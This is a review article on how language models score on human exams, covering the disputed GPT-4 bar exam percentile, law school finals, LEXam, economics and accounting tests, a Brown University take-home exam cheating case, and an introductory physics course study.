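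The multiple-choice answers earned 157 points on the exam's scale. Katz and colleagues counted 84 of 120 points for the essays and 56 of 80 for the performance test, for a total of 297. Both written scores are 70% of the maximum, the same share as 4.2 out of 6. Bar examiners instead scale the written scores so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice part, so the 140 points for writing are an approximation. The total is still 27 points above the passing score in a state that requires 270. With the same multiple-choice result and the same conversion, GPT-4 would have passed with an average of about 3.4 out of 6 on the written parts.

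### The 90th-percentile claim

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it announced that the model had done better than about 90% of candidates on a simulated bar exam. The company listed sources for its percentiles on other exams but not for this one. Katz and colleagues mentioned a percentile only in a footnote to their draft. They had looked up the score in a chart from a recent exam and found that it approached the 90th percentile.

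Others repeated the figure less carefully. Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, gives the result in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* as 75% on the bar exam and "good enough to place in the 90th percentile". But 75% was GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice part, while the percentile referred to its total score.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, recalculated GPT-4's percentile from the total score of 298 that OpenAI had reported. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, but until 2019 Illinois published separate charts for the February and July sittings of its own, similar bar exam. The 90th percentile that OpenAI reported matches the February chart. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it at least once. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score was about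 264 in the February chart, compared with 282 in July. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% of the total nationally. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only, Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. Their average is 143.8 on the multiple-choice part, and he took it to be the same on the written part, which gives 287.6 in total. He worked out the standard deviation from the pass mark and pass rate in New York, and his percentile table implies a value of about 35. The percentile then follows from

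$$\frac{298 - 287.6}{35} \approx 0.30$$

GPT-4 scored 0.30 standard deviations above the average, which is at about the 62nd percentile if scores follow a bell curve.

GPT-4 outscored about 45% of the first-time candidates who passed. Out of every 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270, which is a fail in most states, and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including all 31 who failed, which leaves 31 of the 69 who passed. Martínez gives the 45th percentile in his detailed results but the 48th in his abstract. The 48th fits a score of 300, so the 45th is probably correct for GPT-4's score of 298.

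| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers and marks are the same in every row, but its percentile for the whole exam falls by half from the first row to the last. The drop is this large because GPT-4 scored near the middle of the range, where many candidates have similar scores. A score of 340 would drop only from above the 99th percentile among February candidates to the 90th among those who passed.

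First-time candidates are the natural group for comparing GPT-4 with typical law graduates, and candidates who passed are better for comparing it with new lawyers. February candidates are probably not the best comparison group for any question.

The 15th percentile for writing is the least certain figure in the table. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam. He acknowledges that this assumption is implausible, since some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice results. Including those people would probably raise GPT-4's percentile somewhat.

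Katz and his co-author Michael Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile estimate when Reuters asked them about the criticism for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the estimate conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither point answers the objection that most February candidates are retaking the exam, and Martínez has the stronger case on this.

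His paper also shows that GPT-4's score depends on the prompt. Using the original researchers' methods, he ran the multiple-choice part 50 times and got almost exactly their result, 75.6%. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when the prompt only asked GPT-4 to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% when he added worked examples and detailed instructions. Those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates on this part of the exam. Changing the temperature had no significant effect.

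### The dispute over the essay marks

Martínez also questioned whether GPT-4 had earned its points for writing. Official examiners receive training, work from a detailed guide to each question and first mark 30 practice essays to make sure they apply the same standard. Two of the original researchers, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked GPT-4's answers themselves, knowing that GPT-4 had written them. Instead of an official guide, they used sample answers from successful candidates in Maryland. The state describes these as neither average nor perfect and does not say what marks they received, so it is unclear what mark a comparable answer should get.

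The two markers replied that they had debated every score and had deliberately been somewhat strict. They also gave samples of the answers to other lawyers, in at least some cases without saying where the answers came from, and these lawyers gave the same or higher marks. The markers argued that any remaining error was unlikely to change the conclusion that GPT-4 had passed.

Martínez largely accepts that GPT-4 passed, since the marks would have to be wildly wrong for it to have failed. Its percentile is much less certain, because a far smaller marking error would change it. Nine fewer points for its writing would drop GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written parts.

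Official marking would not have removed all doubt either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one examiner gave three answers to a Thai bar exam question 1 or 2 points each, while two others gave them 6 to 8. These were among the most disputed answers, so they do not show how much examiners usually disagree. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, also used as a marker, gave the same answers 7.5 to 8 points. Its comments included criticism of wrong or incomplete reasoning, but it gave high marks because the final conclusion was correct.

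### Maryland's finals from 2023 to 2026

Professors at the University of Maryland have repeatedly given OpenAI's models their law school finals and graded them on the same curve as their students. Martínez cites their early results for GPT-4, which included a B in tax and a C- in criminal law. GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from D to B+. In spring 2025, the reasoning model o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). The improvement from GPT-4-turbo to o3 took three semesters.

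The professors could explain two of o3's lower grades. In administrative law, where o3 got its B, its training data did not include the Supreme Court decision that overruled *Chevron*, a central case on when courts should accept a government agency's reading of a law. In secured transactions, they had forgotten to give o3 an important part of the exam instructions.

The professors also gave o3 a professor's complete class notes for one course, about 70,000 words, and it did slightly worse with them. This was a single exam, so the difference could easily be chance, but the professors point out that models can perform worse when they have more text to process. Their grading in 2025 was not fully blind. For the next round, they proposed having the registrar put the model's answers into the normal exam software, with a few spelling and grammar mistakes added, so that nobody could tell them from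 a student's.

In spring 2026 the professors gave their finals to GPT-5.5, at a higher reasoning setting than o3 had used. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists two A+s, "three As, two As" and a B+. One of the two groups of As was almost certainly meant to be A-minuses, probably the second, because the list runs from best to worst. The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and may have done worse. They suggested that models had reached a plateau on law exams, but said the result could be noise and progress might resume.

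Whether o3 or the newer GPT-5.5 did better depends on which exams are counted. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.33 and each step down subtracts a third of a point, o3 averaged 3.79 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.92, if two of GPT-5.5's As were A-s. Without the two exams that the professors had explanations for, o3's average rises to 4.00. Both differences are small, and the first amounts to three grade steps across eight exams. The exams and the students in the comparison group also differed between the two years, so these results cannot show whether GPT-5.5 was slightly better than o3, slightly worse or about the same.

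The curve limits what the grades can show, because an answer far better than the best student's gets the same A+ as one that is only slightly better. The professors describe GPT-5.5's performance as "far short of superhuman", but a grade can't show superhuman performance. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by comparing models directly with law professors.

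However, the limit does not fully explain the lack of progress, because GPT-5.5 had room to improve on the six of eight exams where it got less than an A+.

The professors also see signs of a plateau on other legal tests. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a ranking of models on a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56%, followed by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. But scores could also level off if many of the questions that models still get wrong are ambiguous or have faulty answer keys. I would treat the plateau as a reasonable hypothesis for this kind of test, not as an established limit on legal ability.

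### LEXam and the effect of more options

Eight finals are too few for precise comparisons between models. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger set of questions, taken from 340 exams in 116 law courses at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023. The current version has 7,537 questions in English and German, up from 4,886 in an earlier version, and covers Swiss, European and international law. Of these questions, 2,841 require a written answer and 4,696 are multiple choice. Each written question comes with a professor's model answer and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issues to spot and which rules to recall or apply.

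GPT-5 scored highest on the written questions, with 70.2 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.9 and GPT-4o 56.9. Newer models did not always do better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 62.8, almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored only 55.4. Models generally did better in English than in German and better on international than on Swiss law. The English and German questions come from different exams, so the results don't show how much of the gap between them is due to language.

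Fan and colleagues had three language models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) compare each answer with the professor's and used the lowest of the three marks, so these scores are not exam grades. Using the lowest mark keeps a single high mark from inflating the result, but it also pushes scores down. The marking instructions reward answers structured like the professor's, so a good argument along different lines may lose points.

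Three legal experts independently marked 50 answers to check the method. Their marks differed by 1.95 points on average on a ten-point scale. The researchers then compared each expert's marks, and those of the combined model marker, with the average of the other two experts' marks. The model marker was closer in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases, depending on the expert.

Research on American law exams also supports using models as markers. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) found correlations of up to 0.93 between a model's grades and a human's when the model had a detailed rubric. A high correlation means the two rank the answers similarly, but one may still be consistently more generous. Automatic marks are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether one would have passed. Fan and colleagues also had no access to the Zurich students' results, so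 the scores cannot be converted to a class rank or percentile.

Each multiple-choice question lists legal statements, and the options are combinations of them, such as "only i and iii". Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations. The researchers took 385 questions with five statements and offered the correct combination along with 3, 7, 15 or all 31 of the wrong ones.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
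|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |

Accuracy fell steeply as the number of options grew, although the law in the questions stayed the same. Random guessing would score 25% with four options and about 3% with 32, but this explains only part of the fall. Corrected for guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy still drops from 58% to 34%.

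Most of the rest probably comes from partial knowledge. With four options, a model that is sure about one statement can rule out about half of the wrong combinations. With all 32 combinations as options, it has to judge every statement correctly. If a model gets each statement right with probability q, independently of the others, it will answer q⁵ of these questions correctly. Gemini's 35.6% corresponds to a q of about 81%, and DeepSeek-V3's 16.0% to about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. A fairly small difference in accuracy per statement therefore produces a large difference in the score.

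The number of answer options can change how models rank. Among the seven models that Fan and colleagues tested with different numbers of options, DeepSeek-V3 came third with four options and last with 32. The effect would differ in size on the bar exam, where examiners write wrong answers to be tempting instead of drawing them at random.

On the main set of 16-option questions, models from late 2025 and early 2026 did best. GPT-5.2 got 52.5% right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 52.4% and Qwen3.5-plus got 43.8%, compared with about 6% for guessing. The researchers made all the multiple-choice questions by recombining statements from only 398 original multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions. The set therefore contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests, and the 0.1-point difference between the top two models is not meaningful.

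## Economics, accounting and business exams

Economics has a standard test that allows a model to be compared with students across the United States, rather than with one class as on a law school final. The Test of Understanding in College Economics (TUCE) covers the material of a first university course. It has one paper on microeconomics (households, firms and individual markets) and one on macroeconomics (the economy as a whole), each with 30 four-option multiple-choice questions. Thousands of students have taken it at the start and end of their courses, and their scores are summarized in published norms.

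Most students find the test hard. After a microeconomics course, students answer an average of 12.77 of the 30 questions correctly, up from 9.39 before it. In macroeconomics, the average rises from 9.80 to 14.19. Random guessing would give an average of 7.5.

Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, gave ChatGPT the microeconomics and macroeconomics versions of the test on February 8, 2023. They entered one question at a time with its options, gave no feedback, and marked an answer wrong if it named more than one option. ChatGPT got 19 questions right in microeconomics, which put it at the 91st percentile of students who had finished the course, and 26 right in macroeconomics, which put it at the 99th percentile.

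The microeconomics percentile is much more impressive than the underlying score of 63%. The exam had only 30 questions, so the Wilson interval runs from 46% to 78%, and its lower end is barely above the average student's score of 43%. The macroeconomics result is much more secure.

In microeconomics, ChatGPT missed two of the three questions on supply and demand, as well as questions on elasticity, utility and comparative advantage. One question depended on an image it could not see. In macroeconomics, it missed two of the five questions on the tools of monetary policy and one on the components of GDP. It missed the exchange-rate question on both exams. Some of its wrong answers were ones no student would give, such as declaring all four options correct or choosing an option that was not listed. The researchers could not print the questions for copyright reasons, so it is hard to tell why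 ChatGPT missed each one.

### Caplan's midterm and the bet

A month earlier, Bryan Caplan's *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* had reported a much worse result. Caplan, who teaches economics at George Mason University, tested ChatGPT on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. The exam has six true-or-false statements, each worth 2 points for the verdict and 8 for the explanation, and two short-answer questions worth 20 points each. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, when 60 was enough for an A. Caplan knew he was marking ChatGPT's answers, but he used the answer key and grade boundaries he had already set for his students.

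One statement was that mechanics' wages will definitely rise if the government starts licensing them and the quality of their work stays the same. The statement is true because licensing keeps some people out of the trade, which reduces supply, and demand has no reason to fall. ChatGPT called it false and suggested that licensing might increase the number of mechanics.

Another question gave the hourly output of American workers (7 units of steel or 3 meals) and Mexican workers (1 unit of steel or 2 meals). Students had to show with numbers how immigration could make Americans more productive. The answer depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up less of one good to make the other. An American gives up less than half a meal for each unit of steel, while a Mexican gives up two meals. ChatGPT instead compared 7 with 1, which shows only that Americans make more steel per hour.

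Caplan had predicted a C-, and the D confirmed his view that enthusiasts were overrating the technology. In *AI Bet!*, he set out a $500 bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI. Barnett would win if, by January 30, 2029, an AI of his choice took each of Caplan's six most recent midterms once and got an A or A- on at least five. Caplan's main argument was that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised.

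GPT-4 took Bryan Caplan's midterm a little over two months after an earlier GPT model got a D on it, according to the dates in Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class.

| Question | Points available | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts and the demand for labour | 10 | 4 | 6 |
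| Paul Krugman's view of productivity and jobs | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Licensing of mechanics | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Steven Landsburg's view of immigration | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Credit markets and the choice to stay in education | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| IQ and the return on a degree | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| Immigration and comparative advantage | 20 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | 73 |

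GPT-4 got full marks only on the two questions about what a named economist had argued, where a model trained on a wide range of text has an obvious advantage over a student. A reader of Caplan's newsletter, Bet On It, replaced those two marks with GPT-4's average on the other true-or-false questions and got a total of 63.5, still an A. GPT-4 again gave the wrong verdict on the licensing question. On comparative advantage, it gave a worked example but also wrote that Mexican workers were more productive at making meals, although the question says they make 2 an hour and Americans make 3. Caplan took no points off for this.

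Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023 and perhaps an A by 2029. He did not concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning it by luck.

Bryan Caplan first attributed the jump in scores on his economics midterm to contamination, since he had put the exam and his suggested answers online in January. People he trusted told him that GPT-4's training text ended before then. He then tested GPT-4 on an exam from a course he had never taught before, and it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023).

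In one of the new questions, government action in a pandemic saves 800,000 years of life but lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. GPT-4 correctly calculated that the loss exceeds the gain once the population passes 80 million. Its worst result was 10 out of 15, on a question about whether a charity should fund a universal basic income experiment. Caplan's answer was that an experiment might persuade supporters that the policy is a mistake. He deducted points partly because GPT-4 missed this, and a student who disagreed with him could have lost the same points.

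Because the exam was new, GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorised the answers. But one question was about an essay that Caplan had already published, and GPT-4's training data may well have included the essay or discussions of it.

### Exams on which the textbook answer is wrong

*GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), a post on the economist Landsburg's blog The Big Questions, reports almost the opposite result from the same spring. Landsburg took nine questions from recent finals in his second-year course at the University of Rochester and turned the graphs into equations so that the model could read them. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90, and the older ChatGPT scored zero.

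One question on Steve Landsburg's economics exam supposes that a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price, and asks which a shopper who likes both equally should buy to do what is best for society. Competition pushes the price of a pear down to the cost of producing one more, while a monopolist charges more than that cost, so at equal prices the apple costs less to produce and the shopper should buy it. GPT-4 recommended the pear, explaining correctly that monopolies are inefficient. Claude 3 Opus made the same mistake a year later, according to Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024). It reached the right answer after several rounds of leading questions, which someone who didn't already know the answer would be unlikely to ask.

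GPT-4 also applied standard rules where they didn't fit. It set a new grocery monopoly's price at marginal cost, the price competing shops would charge. For a diner that could charge an entry fee, it used the ordinary monopoly pricing rule, although the owner would earn more by charging a high fee and selling burgers for less.

The marking was strict, and the answer key was flawed. The grocery question was about how many of a town's 20 families would leave once the monopoly raised its price, and Landsburg's answer was four. He later corrected the monopoly price to $7.50. Under his equations, that price costs each family about $45 a month, which is more than any of them would pay for a home there, so all 20 would leave. GPT-4 gave no number, so the correction would not have helped it.

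The questions probably account for most of the difference between GPT-4's 73% on Caplan's exam and its 4% on Landsburg's. Landsburg writes questions that someone reciting the textbook will get wrong, and he gave no credit for material that students should know before the course. Caplan gave partial credit for relevant points even when the reasoning was incomplete. Each exam had a single marker who knew he was grading a machine, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how much economics GPT-4 knew.

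### A business school final

Business exams put more weight on calculation. For *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT five questions from his operations management final exam at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. He graded the answers B to B- overall, which would have been just enough to excuse a student from the course.

ChatGPT got an A+ for finding the bottleneck (the slowest step) in an iron plant, which required it to work out the hourly capacity of two reactors from their size and processing time. It also got an A+ for calculating how much stock an art dealer needs. It did worse when two kinds of cranberries shared some of the machines in a plant but not others. Five docks each took 8 minutes to unload a truck carrying 75 barrels, so the plant could receive

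$$5 \times \frac{60}{8} \times 75 = 2812.5$$

barrels an hour. ChatGPT multiplied by 8 instead of dividing by it, and gave the product of 5, 8 and 75 as 300 when it is 3,000. It then named the dryer as the bottleneck, with a capacity of 600 barrels an hour, even though its own figure for the docks was lower. The dryer happens to be correct. Terwiesch gave the answer a C at best, but on a multiple-choice exam it would have earned full marks.

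The reverse happened with a question on Kanban, a Japanese system for controlling production. Terwiesch had included the statement that Kanban always reduces inventory as a trap. ChatGPT accepted it but added "if implemented correctly", and Terwiesch gave the answer an A+, although a machine marking only the choices would have counted it wrong.

The last calculation was the average wait at a voting machine. Ten voters arrive at random each hour and take 5 minutes each on average, so the machine is busy 5/6 of the time. The standard formula gives

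$$5 \times \frac{5/6}{1 - 5/6} = 25 \text{ minutes}$$

ChatGPT's first answer was 50 minutes, which is the time the machine is in use each hour, not the wait. After a hint and a second attempt, it gave 30 minutes, which wrongly includes the voter's own 5 minutes at the machine. The next day it answered the original question correctly without a hint. Terwiesch wondered whether it had learned from him or he had been lucky. Luck is more likely, because a model's answers vary so much between attempts.

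### More than 25,000 accounting questions

For *The ChatGPT Artificial Intelligence Chatbot* (Wood, Achhpilia and colleagues, 2023), more than 300 accounting teachers from 186 institutions in 14 countries entered their own questions into ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023 and marked the answers. The 869 assessments contained 25,817 questions, and the teachers also supplied the class averages.

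Students averaged 76.7%, while ChatGPT averaged 47.4%, or 56.5% with half marks for partly correct answers. Even with half marks, it beat the class average on only 15.8% of the assessments. Questions it could not attempt, such as those with images, counted as zero, but they made up only about 2.5% of the total, so they explain little of the gap.

ChatGPT got 68.7% of true-or-false questions fully right, 59.5% of multiple-choice questions, 39.1% of short-answer questions and 28.7% of workout problems, in which students calculate a result, often over several steps. After correction for guessing, the true-or-false score corresponds to knowing about 37% of the answers, compared with 46% for multiple-choice questions with four options.

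ChatGPT came close to the students in auditing and accounting information systems, and was furthest behind in tax, financial and managerial accounting. Wood and colleagues suggest that the weaker subjects involve more mathematics, but they did not separate mathematical from verbal questions within each type. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that ChatGPT made nonsensical arithmetic errors, invented sources and often explained its wrong answers in detail.

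### Newer models

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that by 2026 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including microeconomics, macroeconomics, econometrics and accounting. The figure is for all subjects together, but it suggests that leading models now have little trouble with textbook questions like those in the TUCE.

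The same paper introduces a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, for which the organisers accepted only questions that every model they tried got wrong. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam*, an economist who wrote some describes how difficult it was to meet this requirement. Often one model answered correctly when several others failed, which ruled the question out. The best models could read even deliberately awkward tables of statistical results, but they could beat specialists on one question and then fail a very simple one.

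Of the early weaknesses, uneven performance therefore has the clearest evidence of lasting beyond 2023, although Landsburg tested models that predate the benchmark's release in early 2025. A high average on MMLU does not show whether newer models are still misled by questions like his, because few textbook questions are built that way.

### The take-home exam at Brown

A case at Brown University in 2026 gives indirect evidence about how language models perform on advanced written exams. Roberto Serrano normally holds supervised exams in his course on welfare economics and social choice theory, a mathematical subject. After a shooting on campus in December 2025, he let students take the closed-book midterm at home. The Brown Daily Herald (2026) reported that the median was 98% and that 40 of the 86 students got 100%. The average was 96%, compared with 65–80% in earlier years, although Serrano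 had made the exam harder.

The professor and his teaching assistants then gave the questions to ChatGPT. On one problem, it produced an odd, convoluted proof instead of the direct one, and so did numerous students (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*). If most of the students did copy from ChatGPT, their marks suggest that it could answer nearly the whole exam correctly, whereas in 2023 it made arithmetic errors. But none of these reports gives a mark for ChatGPT's own answers.

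Serrano made the final a supervised exam. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine did not turn up, according to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*. The other 59 averaged 48.6%, while no earlier class had averaged below 65%. Fortune (2026) reports that 22 of the 27 who did not take the final had scored 100 on the midterm, and that 19 of those who took it failed.

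The shared proof is the best evidence of copying, since many students are unlikely to have found the same roundabout argument independently. The 47-point drop in the average does not measure how much ChatGPT raised midterm marks, because the two exams had different questions and students had unlimited time at home. The class was also nearly three times its usual size, and Serrano suspected that many students had enrolled because of the take-home exams. Students who relied on ChatGPT during the term may also have learned less.

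A controlled comparison at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found no such collapse. In an antitrust economics course, one section of 29 students could use AI tools with guidance, while another section of 28 could not. The university reports no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested the use of AI while learning, whereas Serrano suspected his students of using it to answer the exam.

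## Physics exams

The idea that language models make the same mistakes as beginners comes largely from a study of one physics course. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave ChatGPT the homework, class questions, programming exercises and final exam from a first-year course he had taught at Michigan State University, along with a standard test of understanding. The calculus-based course covers mechanics and some thermodynamics in the first semester, then electricity, magnetism and a little modern physics in the second. Kortemeyer used the January 9, 2023 version of ChatGPT and marked each part by the same rules he had used for his students.

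| Part | Marking rule | Result | Weight in course grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force Concept Inventory | One answer per question | 60% (18 of 30) | None |
| Homework | Up to five attempts, with hints | 55% | 20% |
| Class questions | Full credit if right, 60% credit if wrong | 93% | 5% |
| Programming exercises | Corrections allowed, 20% bonus available | 120% | 5% |
| Final exam | First answer only, no hints | 47% (14 of 30) | 70% |

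He concluded that ChatGPT would narrowly pass the course while showing many of the preconceptions and errors of a beginner.

### The Force Concept Inventory and its misconceptions

A concept inventory is a validated multiple-choice test of understanding whose wrong answers match known misconceptions. The Force Concept Inventory (FCI), one of the most influential in physics, has 30 questions on motion and forces, with five options each. It requires almost no arithmetic, so it can identify students who can put numbers into formulas without understanding them. Its designers suggested 60% as the score at which a student has barely begun to use Newton's ideas coherently.

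If someone kicks a puck from the side as it slides across frictionless ice, the puck keeps its forward motion and gains a sideways one, so it moves off diagonally. Many beginners expect it to go in the direction of the kick, as if the kick had cancelled the earlier motion. By Newton's third law, two bodies that push on each other always exert equal forces, but a common belief is that the more active one pushes harder. Students also confuse the individual forces on a body with the net force, which is their sum.

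ChatGPT answered 18 of 30 questions correctly, exactly the threshold set by the test's designers. Kortemeyer traced eight of its 12 wrong answers to three confusions. In four answers, it assumed that a body moves in the direction of the latest force, or that it returns to its earlier motion once the force stops. In two, it assumed that the more active body exerts the larger force, and in two it confused a single force with the net force.

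ChatGPT did not apply these misconceptions consistently. One class question was about a cart that hits a second cart glued to the track. ChatGPT correctly answered that the carts push on each other equally hard, and kept that answer when Kortemeyer objected that the glued cart could exert an infinite force. A student who firmly believed that active bodies push harder would probably have got this question wrong. Kortemeyer described ChatGPT's knowledge as rudimentary and unstable.

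Another wrong answer came from a slip in logic. The question gives the positions of two blocks every 0.2 seconds and asks whether they ever have the same speed. Block B moves 0.40 metres in every interval. Block A moves 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 metres, so the speeds match during the third interval. ChatGPT chose the right method but wrote 0.30 instead of 0.40 for that interval, and concluded that the speeds never matched. Even with its own figures, block A sped up from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second, so it must have reached block B's speed of 2.0 metres per second.

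### Homework, class questions and the final exam

Kortemeyer gave ChatGPT 76 homework problems, mostly with numerical answers. Between attempts, he gave it the kind of help a student might get from classmates or a teaching assistant. ChatGPT solved 55% of the problems, ranging from 68% in thermodynamics to 36% in special relativity. He attributed the difference more to mathematics than to physics, because ChatGPT had persistent trouble with square roots.

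ChatGPT made calculation errors in 25 of the 51 numerical problems. In one, it gave the angle whose tangent is 0.45/0.71 as 18.43 degrees, when the answer is about 32.4 degrees. Kortemeyer suggested that a language model may calculate by matching patterns in text instead of evaluating the formula. Asking ChatGPT to explain each step separately sometimes helped.

Pointing out an error to ChatGPT usually did not help. In a problem about an expanding gas, it found the right formula for the final volume, 65 × 3^(3/5) cubic metres, but gave the result as 82 instead of about 126. As Kortemeyer kept correcting it, it apologised and answered 113, 191 and then 195, changing the formula along the way. He compared this to students who use up their attempts on guesses without thinking about what went wrong.

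The class questions came from a lecture on momentum, in which students answer with handheld clickers. ChatGPT got 10 of 12 right. The course gave 60% credit for wrong answers to encourage participation, so its score was

$$\frac{10 + 2 \times 0.6}{12} \approx 93\%$$

Most students in the course scored lower, but they were meeting the ideas for the first time.

ChatGPT did best on the programming exercises, where it did much better than any of Kortemeyer's students. In one, it had to simulate a negative charge that flies back and forth between two fixed positive charges. Its first program had the force pointing the wrong way and moved the charge twice in each time step. ChatGPT fixed both mistakes after a single comment from Kortemeyer, and adding a graph earned it the bonus.

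The final exam was the strictest test. It was originally multiple choice, but Kortemeyer removed the options so that ChatGPT could not guess the right answer. It got 14 of the 30 questions right (47%). When he read the solutions as he would for a hand-marked exam, he found that five of the 14 right answers rested on flawed reasoning and that five of the wrong answers had only arithmetic errors. These roughly cancel out, and he estimated that marking by hand would have given 46–50%.

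### The course grade and its limits

Kortemeyer combined the parts with typical weights for the course:

$$0.2 \times 55 + 0.05 \times 93 + 0.05 \times 120 + 0.7 \times 47 = 54.55$$

ChatGPT's score of 54.55% earned a grade of 1.5 out of 4.0, which is enough for course credit but below the 2.0 average that students need to graduate. On the exam alone, it would have got a 1.0. Homework, class questions and programming made up 30% of the course grade but 40% of ChatGPT's points, and it had help with the homework and the programming. Kortemeyer estimated that ChatGPT would have reached 60% and a grade of 2.0 if it had been better at arithmetic.

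The grade is uncertain because much of it depends on 30 exam questions. The Wilson interval for a score of 14 out of 30 is 30% to 64%. With the other parts of the grade unchanged, the course total would be between 43% and 66%, and the grade could range from 1.0 or lower to at least 2.0. The calculation also uses a single mechanics final in place of all the exams from both semesters.

Kortemeyer generally counted only ChatGPT's first conversation about each problem, although its answers varied. For example, it solved a thermodynamics problem in the exam, where it had one attempt, but not the same problem with different numbers in the homework, where it had several attempts and help. Kortemeyer was also the only marker, and he knew whose work he was marking.

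ChatGPT could not read images, so Kortemeyer described the figures in words, as one would for a blind student. He acknowledged that this substantially changes a problem, and he called his method "arguably anecdotal". He judged from his teaching experience that ChatGPT resembled a beginner, but he did not compare its wrong answers with a sample of his students' answers. Later studies that made such comparisons found clear differences.

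### GPT-4o on 54 inventories

By 2024, models could take physics tests as students see them. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 concept inventories in up to 35 languages. The inventories cover most of undergraduate physics, as well as astronomy, mathematics and laboratory skills. The researchers submitted each screenshot three times, which produced 14,022 answers.

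GPT-4o averaged 71.1% on the English versions of the tests. Its scores ranged from 85% in thermodynamics to 35% in laboratory skills, which include measurement error and data analysis. In 69% of the comparisons, it beat the published average for students who had finished a course. Laboratory skills was the only subject in which it did worse than students overall. The student average is a fairly low standard, since test designers aim for an average of around 50%.

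Images made the biggest difference to accuracy. GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of text-only questions, 79% of questions with an image that wasn't needed for the answer, and 49% of questions that depended on the image. One of its lowest scores in English was 32%, on a quantum mechanics inventory whose questions were all about graphs and other pictures. In Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, 15 models scored from 21% to about 76% on 102 visual questions.

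GPT-4o's scores also varied with the language of the test. On the FCI, it scored up to 74% in Portuguese but only 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi, about the score expected from blind guessing. It scored highest in English on 27 of the 36 inventories that had at least one translation. The low scores may partly reflect the set-up, because the researchers could not check most of the translations and wrote the instructions in English, so the model often had to handle two languages at once.

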